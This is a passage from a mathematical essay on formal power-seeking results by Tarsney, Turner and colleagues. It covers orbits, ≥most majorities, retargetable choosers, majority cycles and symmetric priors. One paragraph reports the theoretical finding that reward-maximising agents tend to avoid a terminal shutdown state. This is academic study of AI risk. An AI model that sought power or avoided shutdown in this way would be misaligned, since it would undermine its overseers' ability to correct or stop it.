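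Gallow also objects to the step from "useful to have" to "rational to pursue". Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many ends, but Gallow doesn't try to become one because of the time it would take. Thorstad similarly argues that money would be useful but isn't worth robbing a bank for, even with no chance of getting caught. Thorstad adds that arguments for AI catastrophe need the even stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Tarsney's propositions are about choices, so they do support the step from "useful to have" to "rational to pursue", but only where the stronger position gives up nothing. Inclusion doesn't rank robbing the bank above staying at home, because the robbery harms people and an agent that stays at home can avoid that harm.

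### Why scores agree on the ranked pairs

If adding options never lowers a score, a position that has all of another's options scores at least as high. Average attainable value is such a score under every prior over goals, because adding options never lowers the value attainable for any single goal.

Empowerment, a quite different kind of score, measures in bits how much information an agent's choice of strategy can carry to its future state. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) show in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that it can be understood as the radius of the option set under an information-theoretic measure of distance. The table compares empowerment with two scores from the previous section. For Heitzig and Potham's score, the comparison assumes that the person makes no mistakes.

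| Position | Average attainable value, m uniform | Heitzig and Potham's score, goals A, B and C (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Veto | 0.75 | −0.42 | 0.58 |
| Boost | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| No control | 0.50 | −1.58 | 0.00 |

All three scores agree on the five pairs that inclusion ranks, but they disagree about veto and boost. Ties count as agreement. For example, a prior with all its weight on m = 1 gives free choice and veto the same average. The guarantee doesn't cover scores that allow for human error, because extra options may confuse a person and lead to a worse result.

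### Small losses break the ranking

The main weakness of the test is that real choices usually close some options while opening others. Tarsney expects that inclusion will rarely, if ever, rank the options a real agent faces, though it may be a useful approximation, and then considers looser relations that relabel the outcomes first. Gallow proves a related result for one-off decisions. If two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many goals favour each act over the other. Each act offers only a single lottery, so one act includes another only if their lotteries are the same. Inclusion can therefore rank two different positions only if at least one of them leaves the agent something to choose.

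A small loss of control can undo a ranking. If free choice is slightly faulty, so that a random draw from the urn replaces the agent's choice 1% of the time, every outcome has a probability of at least 1/300. Faulty free choice still ranks above boost, which gives every outcome at least 1/5. But it no longer ranks above veto, because a veto can reduce an outcome's probability to zero. For an agent with m = 0, faulty free choice is worth 0.993 and a veto 0.5. The two are still unranked, because a veto is better if m is above about 0.993, though by at most 0.0033.

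## Counting goals by permuting rewards

Inclusion also fails to rank two positions when one offers several new outcomes but lacks an outcome the other offers, because the missing outcome is best under some goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example from the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills Pac-Man immediately. If the player goes right, Pac-Man can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Going right offers more outcomes, but not immediate death, so inclusion doesn't rank the two directions.

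We can instead count how many goals favour each direction. There are infinitely many goals, so we have to count within small groups. For example, one group contains every way of assigning the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Right |
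| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Right |

Four of the six goals favour staying alive. Any other three distinct utilities give the same result, since only their order matters here.

Swapping utilities explains the four-to-two split. The goals in the first two rows favour death. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry turns the first row into the third, and swapping those of death and the apple turns it into the last. The same two swaps turn the second row into the fifth and fourth, respectively. Each goal that favours death therefore yields two that favour survival, and all four of these are different.

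### Orbits and majorities

The six goals in the table form an orbit, which is the set of all goals we can get from one goal by reassigning its values among the outcomes. An orbit is smaller when some values are equal. The goal that assigns 1 to death and 0 to each fruit has an orbit of three goals, one for each outcome that can have the 1. A goal that assigns the same value to every outcome is the only goal in its orbit.

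Goal priors have orbits too. We permute a prior by reassigning the values of every goal in the same way. If a prior gives probability 1 to the agent wanting only to be in one particular state, its orbit contains one such prior for each state. If the states' rewards are independent and identically distributed under a prior, permuting it changes nothing, so its orbit has one member.

Turner and colleagues use orbits to define the relation ≥most. Let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the prior, such as the POWER of two states. Then f₁ ≥most f₂ if, in every orbit,

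number of members with f₁ > f₂ ≥ number of members with f₁ < f₂.

The definition also covers single goals, because a goal can be treated as a prior that is certain of that goal. Orbit members for which the two quantities are equal count for neither side. So in every orbit, the first quantity must be at least as high as the second for at least half of the members.

The requirement covers every orbit, so the relation fails if even one orbit has a majority the other way. A symmetric prior is the only member of its orbit, so if one state's POWER is ≥most another's, its POWER is at least as high under every symmetric prior with bounded rewards, whether the rewards follow a uniform or a skewed distribution.

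In the urn example, permuting goals can't rank veto and boost. The urn treats A, B and C alike, so all the goals in an orbit have the same m and rank the two options the same way. Veto is better for the whole orbit if m is 1/2, and boost is better if m is 0, so ≥most holds in neither direction. For the same reason, ≥most can't rank the faulty free choice above veto, although veto is better only for values of m very close to 1. Counting within orbits helps when positions differ in *which* outcomes they offer, as left and right do in Pac-Man.

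### When one option set contains a copy of another

Checking every orbit directly is impossible, so Turner and colleagues give a condition on the environment that guarantees a majority. One option set contains a copy of another if some relabelling of the states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. The relabelling must consist of swaps, so doing it twice restores every label, but it may leave some states unchanged.

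We can try this on two of the states in their POWER example. At the left state, the agent can stay or shuttle to and from a neighbour. At the right state, it can stay, shuttle to and from a different neighbour, or move to that neighbour and remain there.

Swapping the left state with the right state, and the left neighbour with the right neighbour, turns staying on the left into staying on the right and shuttling on the left into shuttling on the right. The right state's options therefore include a copy of the left state's options, but not the left options themselves, because an agent on the right can't visit the left states.

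In Proposition 6.6, Turner and colleagues show that if one state's option set contains a copy of another's, the first state's POWER is ≥most the other's at every discount factor. The copy may leave out any option that is never the unique best. For the proof, let X be the larger option set, Y the smaller one, and V(X, u) the attainable value of X for goal u. Let φ be the swap, φY the relabelled options, and φu the goal with its values swapped.

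1. Relabelling the options and the goal in the same way changes no values, so V(Y, u) = V(φY, φu).
2. X contains φY, and extra options never lower attainable value, so V(Y, u) ≤ V(X, φu).
3. Step 2 works for any goal, including φu. Swapping φu again gives back u, so V(Y, φu) ≤ V(X, u).
4. Now suppose u is a dissenter, a goal that favours the smaller set. Then V(X, u) < V(Y, u). Putting this together with steps 2 and 3 gives V(Y, φu) ≤ V(X, u) < V(Y, u) ≤ V(X, φu), so φu favours the larger set.
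5. Two different dissenters can't have the same swapped version, because swapping again would have to give back both. Each dissenter therefore has its own agreeing partner in the same orbit, and the dissenters can't be a majority.

The same steps work for a prior if we replace each value with its average over the prior. POWER also leaves out the reward for the starting state, but the argument still holds because the swap exchanges the two starting states as well.

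With γ = 0.9, one exception is the reward function that gives 1 at the left neighbour and 0 everywhere else. The left state is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.74, because the agent can collect the reward on every second step from there. The right state is worth 0. After the swap, the reward is at the right neighbour. The left state is then worth 0, and the right state is worth 9, because the agent can move to the neighbour and stay there.

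The right state's third pattern is outside the copy, and for some goals it is better than every other pattern. By a second clause of the proposition, the reverse relation therefore fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, so at least one orbit has a strict majority for the right state. Some orbits don't, such as the orbit of the goal that gives every state the same reward.

### From states to choices

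Comparing POWER doesn't settle which action an agent will choose at a fork. Proposition 6.9 covers both POWER and the choice of action when the options that remain after going right contain a copy of those that remain after going left. It gives a conclusion about each, with its own condition.

- If the agent can't get back to the fork after going left, going right leads to at least as much POWER for most priors, in the ≥most sense.
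- If the agent can reach the states on either side only by choosing left or right at the fork, going right is optimal for at least as many goals as going left, in every orbit.

Both conclusions hold at every discount factor, but they require a strict symmetry, since the copy must reproduce each state along the way and the step at which the agent reaches it. If the cherry is ten steps away and death is one step away, swapping the two doesn't produce a copy.

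Theorem 6.13 avoids this problem by considering only agents that maximise average reward over an endless future, which is the case γ = 1. Their behaviour affects this average only through the share of time they eventually spend in each state. Turner and colleagues call such a pattern of shares a recurrent state distribution. Suppose one set of these patterns contains a copy of another, and neither set shares a state with any pattern outside both that could be uniquely best. Then, in every orbit, ending up in the first set is optimal for at least as many goals as ending up in the second.

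Turner and colleagues expect regular environments to meet this condition fairly often. In a building with three similar rooms, for example, the patterns available in one room are copies of those in another. However, their theorem concerns where the agent ends up and doesn't specify the route it takes.

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state in which the agent could stay forever. If the agent can also reach another such state with certainty, then for most goals some other pattern is at least as good as staying in the first. With a third such state, the reverse does not hold. A robot that can stand still anywhere in a room will therefore tend not to settle on any particular spot, though it may well pass through that spot.

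Shutdown is different because an agent can't pass through a state it can never leave. If a model represents shutdown as a terminal state, an agent that maximises average reward and could instead settle in several other states will tend to avoid shutdown altogether. In the full Pac-Man game, dying immediately leads to one "game over" state, while surviving for now leaves thousands of long-run patterns open. The result doesn't depend on the game's own scoring, because the count covers every possible way of assigning rewards to its states.

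### How large the majority is

One swap guarantees only that the reward functions favoring the smaller option set are not a majority, which is a weak conclusion when the larger set has thousands of members. Turner and colleagues conjectured that if going right gives 500 times as many options, it is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli proved a version of this.

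Their condition uses n permutations instead of one. Each of them must turn every dissenter into a goal that favours the larger set. The new goals must also be among those under consideration, and no two permutations may ever produce the same goal, even from different dissenters. Every dissenter then has n partners of its own, so

number that agree ≥ n × number that dissent.

The larger set is therefore at least as good for a share of n/(n + 1) or more of the orbit. In Pac-Man, n is 2, so the bound is 2/3, which is exactly the four out of six in the table. If an agent picks among 1,001 end states and one of them is death, n is 1,000 and the share is at least 99.9%.

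The condition about partners is easy to overlook. Turner and Tadepalli construct an artificial decision rule in which three members of an orbit of six dissent and the other three agree. Two swaps each turn all three dissenters into agreeing members. The ratio of agreeing members to dissenters is one to one, because both swaps produce the same three agreeing members. Counting the results of each swap separately would count every agreeing member twice and give a ratio of two to one.

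For option sets, a condition on the copies prevents this. The larger set must contain n copies of the smaller one, and the swap that creates each copy must leave the others unchanged. In Pac-Man, swapping death with the cherry doesn't affect the apple, and swapping death with the apple doesn't affect the cherry.

### Choosers that don't maximise

So far the agent has always picked the best option for its goal, but Turner and Tadepalli show that the counting argument needs only a decision procedure that one can redirect by changing its input. They call a procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if a single permutation of its input turns every choice of the first set into a choice of the second. A procedure that always picks death, whatever utilities it receives, isn't retargetable.

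The table gives the probability of staying alive for five procedures, again using the utilities 10, 5 and 0. Each column covers two of the six goals, because the cherry and the apple can take the other two values in either order.

| Procedure | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pick the worst outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boltzmann choice, temperature 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
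| Satisficing, threshold 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pick an outcome at random | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A Boltzmann chooser picks each outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility divided by a temperature, so it usually picks good outcomes but sometimes makes mistakes. A satisficer picks at random among all outcomes that reach a threshold. For the satisficer, two goals favour survival, none favour death, and the other four are ties, so more goals still favour survival than death.

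The general result covers every procedure whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. If the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, and the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged, the same n-to-one ratio holds.

In the second row, an agent that always picks its *worst* outcome survives for four goals out of six, just as a maximiser does, so the argument depends little on the agent choosing well. Both tend to survive because two of the three outcomes require survival. The result is therefore very general, but a majority count by itself is no evidence that an agent values survival or plans for it.

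The procedure has to be able to bring about the outcomes it selects. Turner and Tadepalli point out that driving to a random destination is different from turning the steering wheel at random. Learning algorithms raise the same issue. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the player must get past traps to collect treasure, the early learning algorithm DQN never learned to leave the first room. Changing the rewards for items in other rooms couldn't redirect it, because it never came across them. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much more effectively, probably can be redirected this way. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so will more often produce agents that keep their options open. Their argument for trained agents is partly informal, unlike the theorem about expected utilities.

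### Permuted inclusion and permuted interiority

Tarsney uses permutations for a similar purpose in decision trees. If we want to predict an agent's choices without knowing its goal, a position's power shouldn't depend on *which* outcomes the agent can bring about from it, so two positions whose option sets differ only in how the outcomes are labelled should have equal power. Permuted inclusion ranks one position at least as high as another if the first's option set contains the second's after some relabelling of the outcomes.

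A symmetric prior gives equal weight to every member of an orbit. So if no orbit has a majority favoring the second position, an agent with a goal drawn from this prior is at least as likely to choose the first as the second. By Proposition 3, permuted inclusion guarantees this, but it doesn't guarantee a strict tendency, even when the first position has options left over.

Tarsney gives an example that we can restate with an urn of six tickets.

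- Going up means a draw from three A tickets, two B and one C.
- Going down means a choice between two urns. One holds two A tickets, three B and one C, and the other holds one A, four B and one C.

Swapping A and B turns the upper urn into the first of the lower urns, so permuted inclusion ranks going down strictly above going up. But C has one ticket in every urn, so only the comparison between A and B matters. Agents that prefer A go up and agents that prefer B go down, and under a symmetric prior the two are equally likely. The extra urn doesn't change the choice, because any agent that wants it would have gone down anyway.

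The extra urn raises the average attainable value. With independent uniform utilities, that average is 0.5 for going up and about 0.528 for going down. Going down therefore has a strictly higher power score, although agents with random goals choose it only half the time.

The example also reveals a gap in Theorem 6.13. Turner and colleagues include a strict clause stating that the reverse relation fails if the larger set has an option outside the copy that is uniquely best for some goal. If the tickets lead to three terminal states, the extra urn is such an option, because it is uniquely best for every goal that prefers B to A. But swapping A and B pairs off the goals on each side exactly, so the reverse relation holds. The main part of the theorem is unaffected, but when outcomes are random, the strict clause alone doesn't establish a strict tendency.

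Proposition 3 has its own gap, because Tarsney allows any relabelling of outcomes, not only swaps. Suppose one urn has three A tickets, two B and one C, and another has one A, three B and two C. Changing A to B, B to C and C to A turns the first urn into the second, so each ranks at least as high as the other. An agent that values only A prefers the first urn, while agents that value only B or only C prefer the second. If a symmetric prior puts nearly all its weight close to these three goals, a random agent is about twice as likely to choose the second urn. The two choices would be equally likely if the proposition held for this relabelling.

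The proof assumes that an option set and its relabelled version are equally likely to contain the better lottery. This is true if the relabelling exchanges the two sets, as a swap does, but it can be false if the relabelling cycles three labels. Requiring the relabelling to be a swap, as Turner and colleagues do, fixes the proposition.

Permuted interiority, the stronger relation, ranks one position above another if the first's option set contains a relabelled version of the second's in its interior. By Proposition 4, an agent with a random goal is strictly more likely, though not certain, to choose the higher position. This proposition builds on Proposition 3, so it also needs the restriction to swaps.

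Changing the six-ticket example shows the effect of the extra room. Suppose going down leads to only one urn, with two A tickets, three B and one C, but lets the agent move 0.03 of probability from any outcome to any other. For a goal that runs from 0 to 1, this adds 0.03 to the value of going down. The upper urn gives A 1/6 more probability and B 1/6 less, so going up is better only if A is worth at least 0.18 more than B. Agents that prefer A by less than that now go down as well. If m is uniform and every ordering of the outcomes is equally likely, 56% of agents go down and 44% go up.

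### What to check before using the theorems

1. **The symmetry has to be exact.** Suppose going right in Pac-Man carries a 1% risk of death whichever fruit the player aims for. No option on the right now gives a fruit for certain, so there is no copy of certain death, and the theorems don't apply. In this case a direct count still works. A 99% chance of a fruit and a 1% chance of death is better than certain death exactly when the fruit is better than death, so every orbit divides as it did before. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and when they fail one has to do the count another way. Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" sets of options to future work.

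2. **The relabelling has to undo itself.** For the n-to-one ratio, the swaps must also leave each other's copies alone.

3. **The discount factor has to match the theorem.** Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 concern average reward. POWER changes continuously as γ approaches 1, so a strict difference in POWER at γ = 1 also holds for γ close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues don't prove the corresponding result for which actions are optimal.

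4. **The permutation has to act on the things the agent cares about.** In Montezuma's Revenge the player starts with five possible actions. If goals assign rewards to first actions, "down" loses to the other four by at least four to one. Now suppose every first action except "down" is fatal, and goals assign rewards to later outcomes. Most goals then favour "down", because nearly all the outcomes lie beyond it.

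5. **More POWER doesn't imply that an action is usually optimal.** In the fork example of Turner and colleagues, the state with more POWER is a detour for most goals, so the two parts of Proposition 6.9 need separate checks.

6. **The model has to fit the theorem.** The results of Turner and colleagues assume a finite environment, an agent that can observe its full state, and optimal behaviour. The retargetability results drop the last assumption, but Turner and Tadepalli don't see how to apply them to infinite environments that the agent observes only in part.

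7. **A majority is a count of goals for one pair of positions.** It becomes a probability only if the permuted goals are equally likely, and majorities for several pairs can form a cycle.

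## When majority counts do not form an ordering

Despite its symbol, ≥most need not be an ordering, because majorities for X over Y and for Y over Z don't guarantee a majority for X over Z. *Natural abstraction convergent preferences over information*, an Alignment Forum post about which information is useful for many goals, describes the pattern that causes this. Suppose three items have these scores, and the three parameters make up a single orbit.

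| Item | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 1 |

X scores higher than Y for parameters 2 and 3, Y scores higher than Z for parameters 1 and 3, and Z scores higher than X for parameters 1 and 2. Each majority is two to one, so X ≥most Y ≥most Z ≥most X, and none of the three relations holds in reverse.

Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. If each parameter is a voter, the first ranks the items Y, Z, X, the second Z, X, Y, and the third X, Y, Z. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but majorities prefer Y to Z, Z to X, and X to Y. Turner and colleagues use the same analogy when they describe the members of an orbit as voting on which state has more POWER, but each of their votes is between only two states.

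The parameters in this table are abstract labels, and the scores are stipulated. In an orbit of goals, the scores are attainable values, which must come from actual option sets. This constraint could rule out cycles, so we need an example of a cycle that meets it.

### A cycle among option sets

The same post gives an example, restated here with rooms and levers. An agent will find itself in one of three rooms, each with probability 1/3, and will pull one of two levers. Each of the six combinations of room and lever leads to a different outcome. Three positions differ in how well the agent can tell which room it is in.

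| Position | Always recognises | Recognises half the time | Never recognises |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
| Q | Room 3 | Room 1 | Room 2 |
| R | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 1 |

When the agent in P doesn't recognise the room, it has to choose a lever without knowing whether it is in room 2 or room 3.

The post reports a computer check of every way to assign the utilities 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 to the outcomes. P is better than Q more often than the reverse, and the same is true of Q over R and R over P. We can also count by hand that, of the 120 goals in the orbit, P is better than Q for 30, Q is better than P for 28, and neither is better for 62. The other two pairs have the same counts, because rotating the room numbers turns P into Q, Q into R, and R into P.

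This covers only one orbit, but ≥most requires a majority or a tie in every orbit. For single goals, a short argument covers the other orbits. A room's stake is the difference in utility between its two levers. The agent loses nothing by not recognising the room if it wants the same lever in both of the rooms it might be in. If it wants different levers, it has to pull the wrong lever in one of them. Its loss is then a third of either half the stake of the room it recognises half the time or the full stake of the room it never recognises, whichever is smaller.

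1. Exchanging a room's two outcomes, or exchanging two rooms, is a permutation of the six outcomes. Every orbit therefore divides into groups in which the same three stakes occur in every order, with every combination of preferred levers.
2. In each group, as many goals cause a loss only in P as cause a loss only in Q, so these goals cancel out.
3. That leaves the goals that cause a loss in both, which are those that want one lever in room 2 and the other lever in rooms 1 and 3. Three different stakes can occur in six orders. If the middle stake is more than twice the smallest, P has the smaller loss in four orders and Q in two. If it is exactly twice the smallest, the count is three to two with one tie, and if it is less, the count is three to three.
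4. Groups with equal or zero stakes never give Q a majority either.

P therefore never loses to Q in an orbit, and it wins in some. Rotating the rooms gives the same result for the other two pairs, so P ≥most Q ≥most R ≥most P, and the reverse relations fail. This is a cycle among option sets, with every permutation of the rewards allowed. The argument is based on counts of single goals, and it doesn't settle whether a cycle can occur in POWER when the orbits consist of priors that mix several goals.

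Suppose we know only that an agent's goal is equally likely to be any member of the orbit with utilities 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Taking each pair of positions separately, our best predictions are that the agent would choose P over Q, Q over R, and R over P. These predictions form a cycle even though no single agent has circular preferences, so we can't use them to determine which position gives the most power.

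### What chains and what doesn't

Turner and Tadepalli prove only what they call limited transitivity, in their Lemma B.1. If W is at least as good as X for every goal, X ≥most Y, and Y is at least as good as Z for every goal, then W ≥most Z. This holds because every goal that favours X over Y also favours W over Z, and every goal that favours Z over W also favours Y over X. Replacing X with W and Y with Z therefore never reduces the number of goals in favour or increases the number against.

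The lemma allows only one majority step, because the goals that make up one majority may not be the same goals that make up the next. Turner and colleagues note this in a footnote about the three states in their POWER example. The terminal state has no more POWER than the left state for most priors, and the left state has no more than the right state for most priors, but it doesn't follow that all three are in that order for most priors. In the first table above, X is above Y for two thirds of the parameters and Y is above Z for two thirds, but both are true only for parameter 3.

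Turner and colleagues establish a majority by showing that one option set contains a relabelled copy of another, but this condition is different from the majority itself. If X contains a relabelled copy of Y, and Y contains a relabelled copy of Z, then X contains a relabelled copy of Z, because we can apply one relabelling after the other. The condition is therefore a preorder, provided any permutation counts as a relabelling. However, both papers accept only relabellings that swap labels in pairs, so that applying the same relabelling twice restores the original labels. Combining two such relabellings may produce one that does not undo itself. For example, swapping A with B and then A with C moves all three labels round in a circle.

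Three urns with no choice at all show the consequence.

- The first has three A tickets, two B and one C.
- The second has two A tickets, three B and one C.
- The third has one A ticket, three B and two C.

Swapping A and B turns the first urn into the second, so they tie in every orbit. Swapping A and C turns the second into the third, so those two also tie. But ≥most does not rank the first and third urns, the pair that exposed the gap in Tarsney's Proposition 3. Among the goals that value a single outcome, two out of three favour the third urn, while among the goals that value two outcomes equally and the other not at all, two out of three favour the first.

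Requiring swaps therefore guarantees a majority for each pair, but the condition is no longer transitive. Allowing any permutation restores transitivity but loses the guarantee of a majority. For example, rotating the labels turns any one of P, Q and R into either of the others, yet the majority counts between them aren't tied.

However, ≥most is transitive if the quantity can only be 0 or 1, such as whether an option is the best in a fixed menu for a given goal. The number of goals that favour X over Y minus the number that favour Y over X then equals X's total across goals minus Y's total, so ≥most ranks options by their totals. *Natural abstraction convergent preferences over information* notes that n-to-one majorities are also transitive for such quantities. Counting how often each option is the best in the menu therefore can't produce a cycle, although counting which of two options is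 better can.

### Totals and sorted lists

We can get a consistent ordering by changing what we compare within each orbit. The first way to do this, from *Natural abstraction convergent preferences over information*, is to add up each position's attainable values over the orbit. X ranks at least as high as Y if X's total is at least as high as Y's in every orbit. This relation is transitive because "at least as high" is transitive for numbers.

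X's total is at least as high in every orbit exactly when its average attainable value is at least as high under every symmetric prior. Differences in scale between unrelated goals don't matter, because totals are compared only within an orbit, where all the goals use the same set of utilities.

The second repair keeps the individual values. For each orbit, it lists X's attainable values and Y's attainable values from highest to lowest. X ranks at least as high as Y if, in every orbit, X's highest value is at least Y's highest, its second-highest is at least Y's second-highest, and so on. (Within an orbit, this is first-order stochastic dominance.) This relation is transitive too.

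Inclusion after relabelling guarantees it, whether or not the relabelling is its own inverse. Suppose X contains σY, a relabelled copy of Y, and let V be attainable value.

1. For every goal u, V(Y, u) = V(σY, σu) ≤ V(X, σu).
2. As u runs through an orbit, σu runs through the same orbit and reaches each goal once.
3. Each value on Y's list therefore has its own partner on X's list that is at least as high, so X's list is at least as high at every place.

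If X's list is at least as high at every place, its total is also at least as high. The sorted-list result also follows from a more general lemma in the post. The lemma is that inclusion after relabelling gives X at least as high an orbit total for any score that never falls when options are added and doesn't change when the options and the goal are relabelled together. If the score is 1 when attainable value reaches some threshold and 0 otherwise, the total is the number of goals for which a position reaches the threshold. X therefore has at least as many such goals at every threshold, which is equivalent to its sorted list being at least as high at every place.

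Both repairs turn the cycles into ties. In the first table, every item has a total of 6 and the sorted list 3, 2, 1. P, Q and R are relabelled copies of one another, so their sorted lists are identical in every orbit. The three urns tie for the same reason.

### Means and majorities

An orbit total measures the average, while a majority count ignores how much each goal gains or loses, so the two can disagree even without a cycle. This happens in the urn example when we compare boost with a position that guarantees A, using the goals under which the best outcome is worth 1, the middle one 0.9 and the worst 0.

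| Place of A in the goal | Guaranteed A | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Worst | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Sum | 1.90 | 2.34 |

Two thirds of the orbit favour guaranteed A, each by at most 0.22. The remaining third favour boost by 0.78, so boost has the higher total. Guaranteed A is higher in the first two places of the sorted lists and boost is higher in the third, so the lists don't rank the two.

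The fork described by Turner and colleagues, in which the branch with more POWER is a detour for most goals, works in much the same way. The two end points on the branch with less POWER are also available on the other branch, which adds a third. With uniform rewards, the extra end point is the best of the three only a third of the time. Otherwise, the best end point is available from either branch, and the branch with fewer options is the better way to reach it.

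A very patient agent loses little by taking the detour compared with what it gains from spending an endless future in a better end point. An average gives a lot of weight to the few goals that gain a better end point, but a majority count weights every goal equally, including the many that lose a little time. Turner and colleagues describe this as the difference between a mean and a "median". The two measures in their example also cover different things, since POWER measures what the agent can do once it has arrived, while the count of optimal actions also reflects the time lost getting there.

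The next table compares the three relations across all orbits of the urn example.

| Pair | ≥most | Orbit totals | Sorted lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice and guaranteed A | Free choice higher | Free choice higher | Free choice higher |
| Veto and guaranteed A | Veto higher | Veto higher | Unranked |
| Boost and guaranteed A | Unranked | Boost higher | Unranked |
| No control and guaranteed A | Unranked | Tie | Unranked |
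| Veto and boost | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |

Sorted lists can't rank veto above guaranteed A, because an agent that likes A best gets a value of 1 from guaranteed A, and a veto can't match that unless two outcomes tie for best. Orbit totals rank the most pairs, but they let higher values for some goals offset lower values for others. None of the three ranks veto against boost, because m is the same for every goal in an orbit.

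### Which relation to report

The majority count is the right measure for predicting which of two options an agent with an unknown goal would pick. A report should give it separately for each pair, along with the number of ties. In the lever example, 62 of the 120 goals favour neither P nor Q, so reporting only that P beats Q by 30 to 28 would misleadingly suggest a close contest between two quite different positions. Reports shouldn't combine pairwise majorities into a ranking unless the quantity takes only the values 0 and 1.

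Suppose option set A has an n-to-one majority over option set B when we count optimal choices. Then it is at least n times as likely that only A is optimal as that only B is, under any symmetric prior that makes such cases possible. But A may not be n times as likely as B to be optimal overall, because both can be optimal at once. Both are optimal for a goal that values all outcomes equally, and a symmetric prior can put nearly all its weight on such goals, which makes A and B almost equally likely to be optimal.

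Sorted lists are the better default for ranking three or more positions by power. They form a consistent ordering, follow directly from inclusion after relabelling, and don't let large gains for some goals offset losses for others. If sorted lists leave too many pairs unranked, orbit totals can rank some of them, and the report should then say that these extra rankings rely on averaging.

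## What the permutation count assumes about goals

Counting each member of an orbit once is already a way of weighting goals, even though it seems to avoid choosing a prior over them. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that saying something holds for "most" goals implies that "we have endowed each orbit with the counting measure", although designers may be more likely to specify some members than others.

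For individual goals we can say exactly what the count assumes. It assumes that the prior is symmetric, and nothing more.

### Symmetric priors shuffle the utilities

With finitely many outcomes, every symmetric prior (one that relabelling the outcomes leaves unchanged) is equivalent to a two-step process. The first step chooses a collection of utilities, such as 10, 5 and 0, by any method. The second step assigns them to the outcomes at random, with every assignment equally likely.

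1. Draw a goal from the symmetric prior and shuffle its values with a random permutation. Each permutation leaves the prior unchanged, so the shuffled goal has the same distribution as the original one.
2. Shuffling never takes a goal out of its orbit, so the first draw fixes the orbit.
3. Within the orbit, the shuffle reaches every member with the same probability. If some utilities are equal, several permutations lead to the same goal, but their number is the same for every member.
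4. The prior is therefore a mixture of even distributions, each spread over one orbit.

Suppose that in every orbit at least as many goals favour X as favour Y. Then a goal drawn from any of these even distributions, or from any mixture of them, is at least as likely to favour X as to favour Y. Conversely, if more goals in some orbit favour Y than favour X, a prior spread evenly over that orbit alone is symmetric and makes Y more likely to be favoured. So X ≥most Y holds for single goals exactly when a goal drawn from any symmetric prior is at least as likely to favour X as to favour Y. The same proof works for n-to-one majorities.

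The count therefore assumes a whole class of priors, the symmetric ones. These priors can differ in everything set by the first step of the deal: how large the utilities are, how they cluster, and whether most agents are easy or hard to please. The count can't rank veto against boost because that ranking depends on m, the value of the middle outcome, which varies across these priors. But under every symmetric prior, each outcome is equally likely to get the highest utility.

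Tarsney defends symmetry as a description of ignorance. If we know nothing about an agent's final goals, we have no reason to expect a high utility on one outcome rather than another. Tarsney's two further conditions on a random agent's prior don't change which pairs the count ranks. If a symmetric prior makes the agent more likely to choose Y than X, this stays true when we drop any goals that give all outcomes equal utility and mix in a very small share of a prior that covers every region of possible goals. For decision trees, ≥most on single goals therefore ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when Tarsney's random agent is at least as likely to choose X as Y, whatever the details of its prior.

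Turner and colleagues also count over the relabelled versions of a whole prior. This extends the result to asymmetric priors, but applying it to a particular one still requires the same symmetry assumption, now about priors instead of goals. Someone who holds one asymmetric prior can't conclude anything about it from a majority of its relabelled versions, because it may be one of the exceptions. They would need a reason to treat all the relabelled versions as equally likely.

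### How strong the assumption is

A symmetric prior over utility functions rules out learning what an agent likes from examples. Suppose the outcomes are worlds with 0 to 100 paperclips, and we learn that an agent's utility rises with every paperclip from 0 to 98. The agent is still as likely to prefer 99 paperclips to 100 as the reverse, because the last two utilities are assigned at random like all the others.

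Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, arrive at the same class of priors by studying search algorithms, which look for good points of an unknown function by trying one point after another. A function gives each point a value, just as a goal gives each outcome a utility. They prove that all algorithms that never try a point twice perform equally well on average exactly when the prior gives the same probability to every function in an orbit. If goals had a symmetric prior, no strategy for finding an agent's favourite outcome would do better on average than trying outcomes in alphabetical order.

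A set of goal functions is closed under permutation if it contains every relabelled version of each of its members. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that, when all functions in a set are equally likely, search algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

Sets of goals that are closed under permutation are rare. Igel and Toussaint count them in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, using the fact that a closed set must consist of whole orbits. With three outcomes and three utility levels, there are 27 goals, which form 10 orbits. So 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 of the 2^27 − 1 (about 134 million) non-empty sets are closed, or about one in 131,000. With eight outcomes and two utility levels, their formula gives a closed fraction of about 4 × 10^−75.

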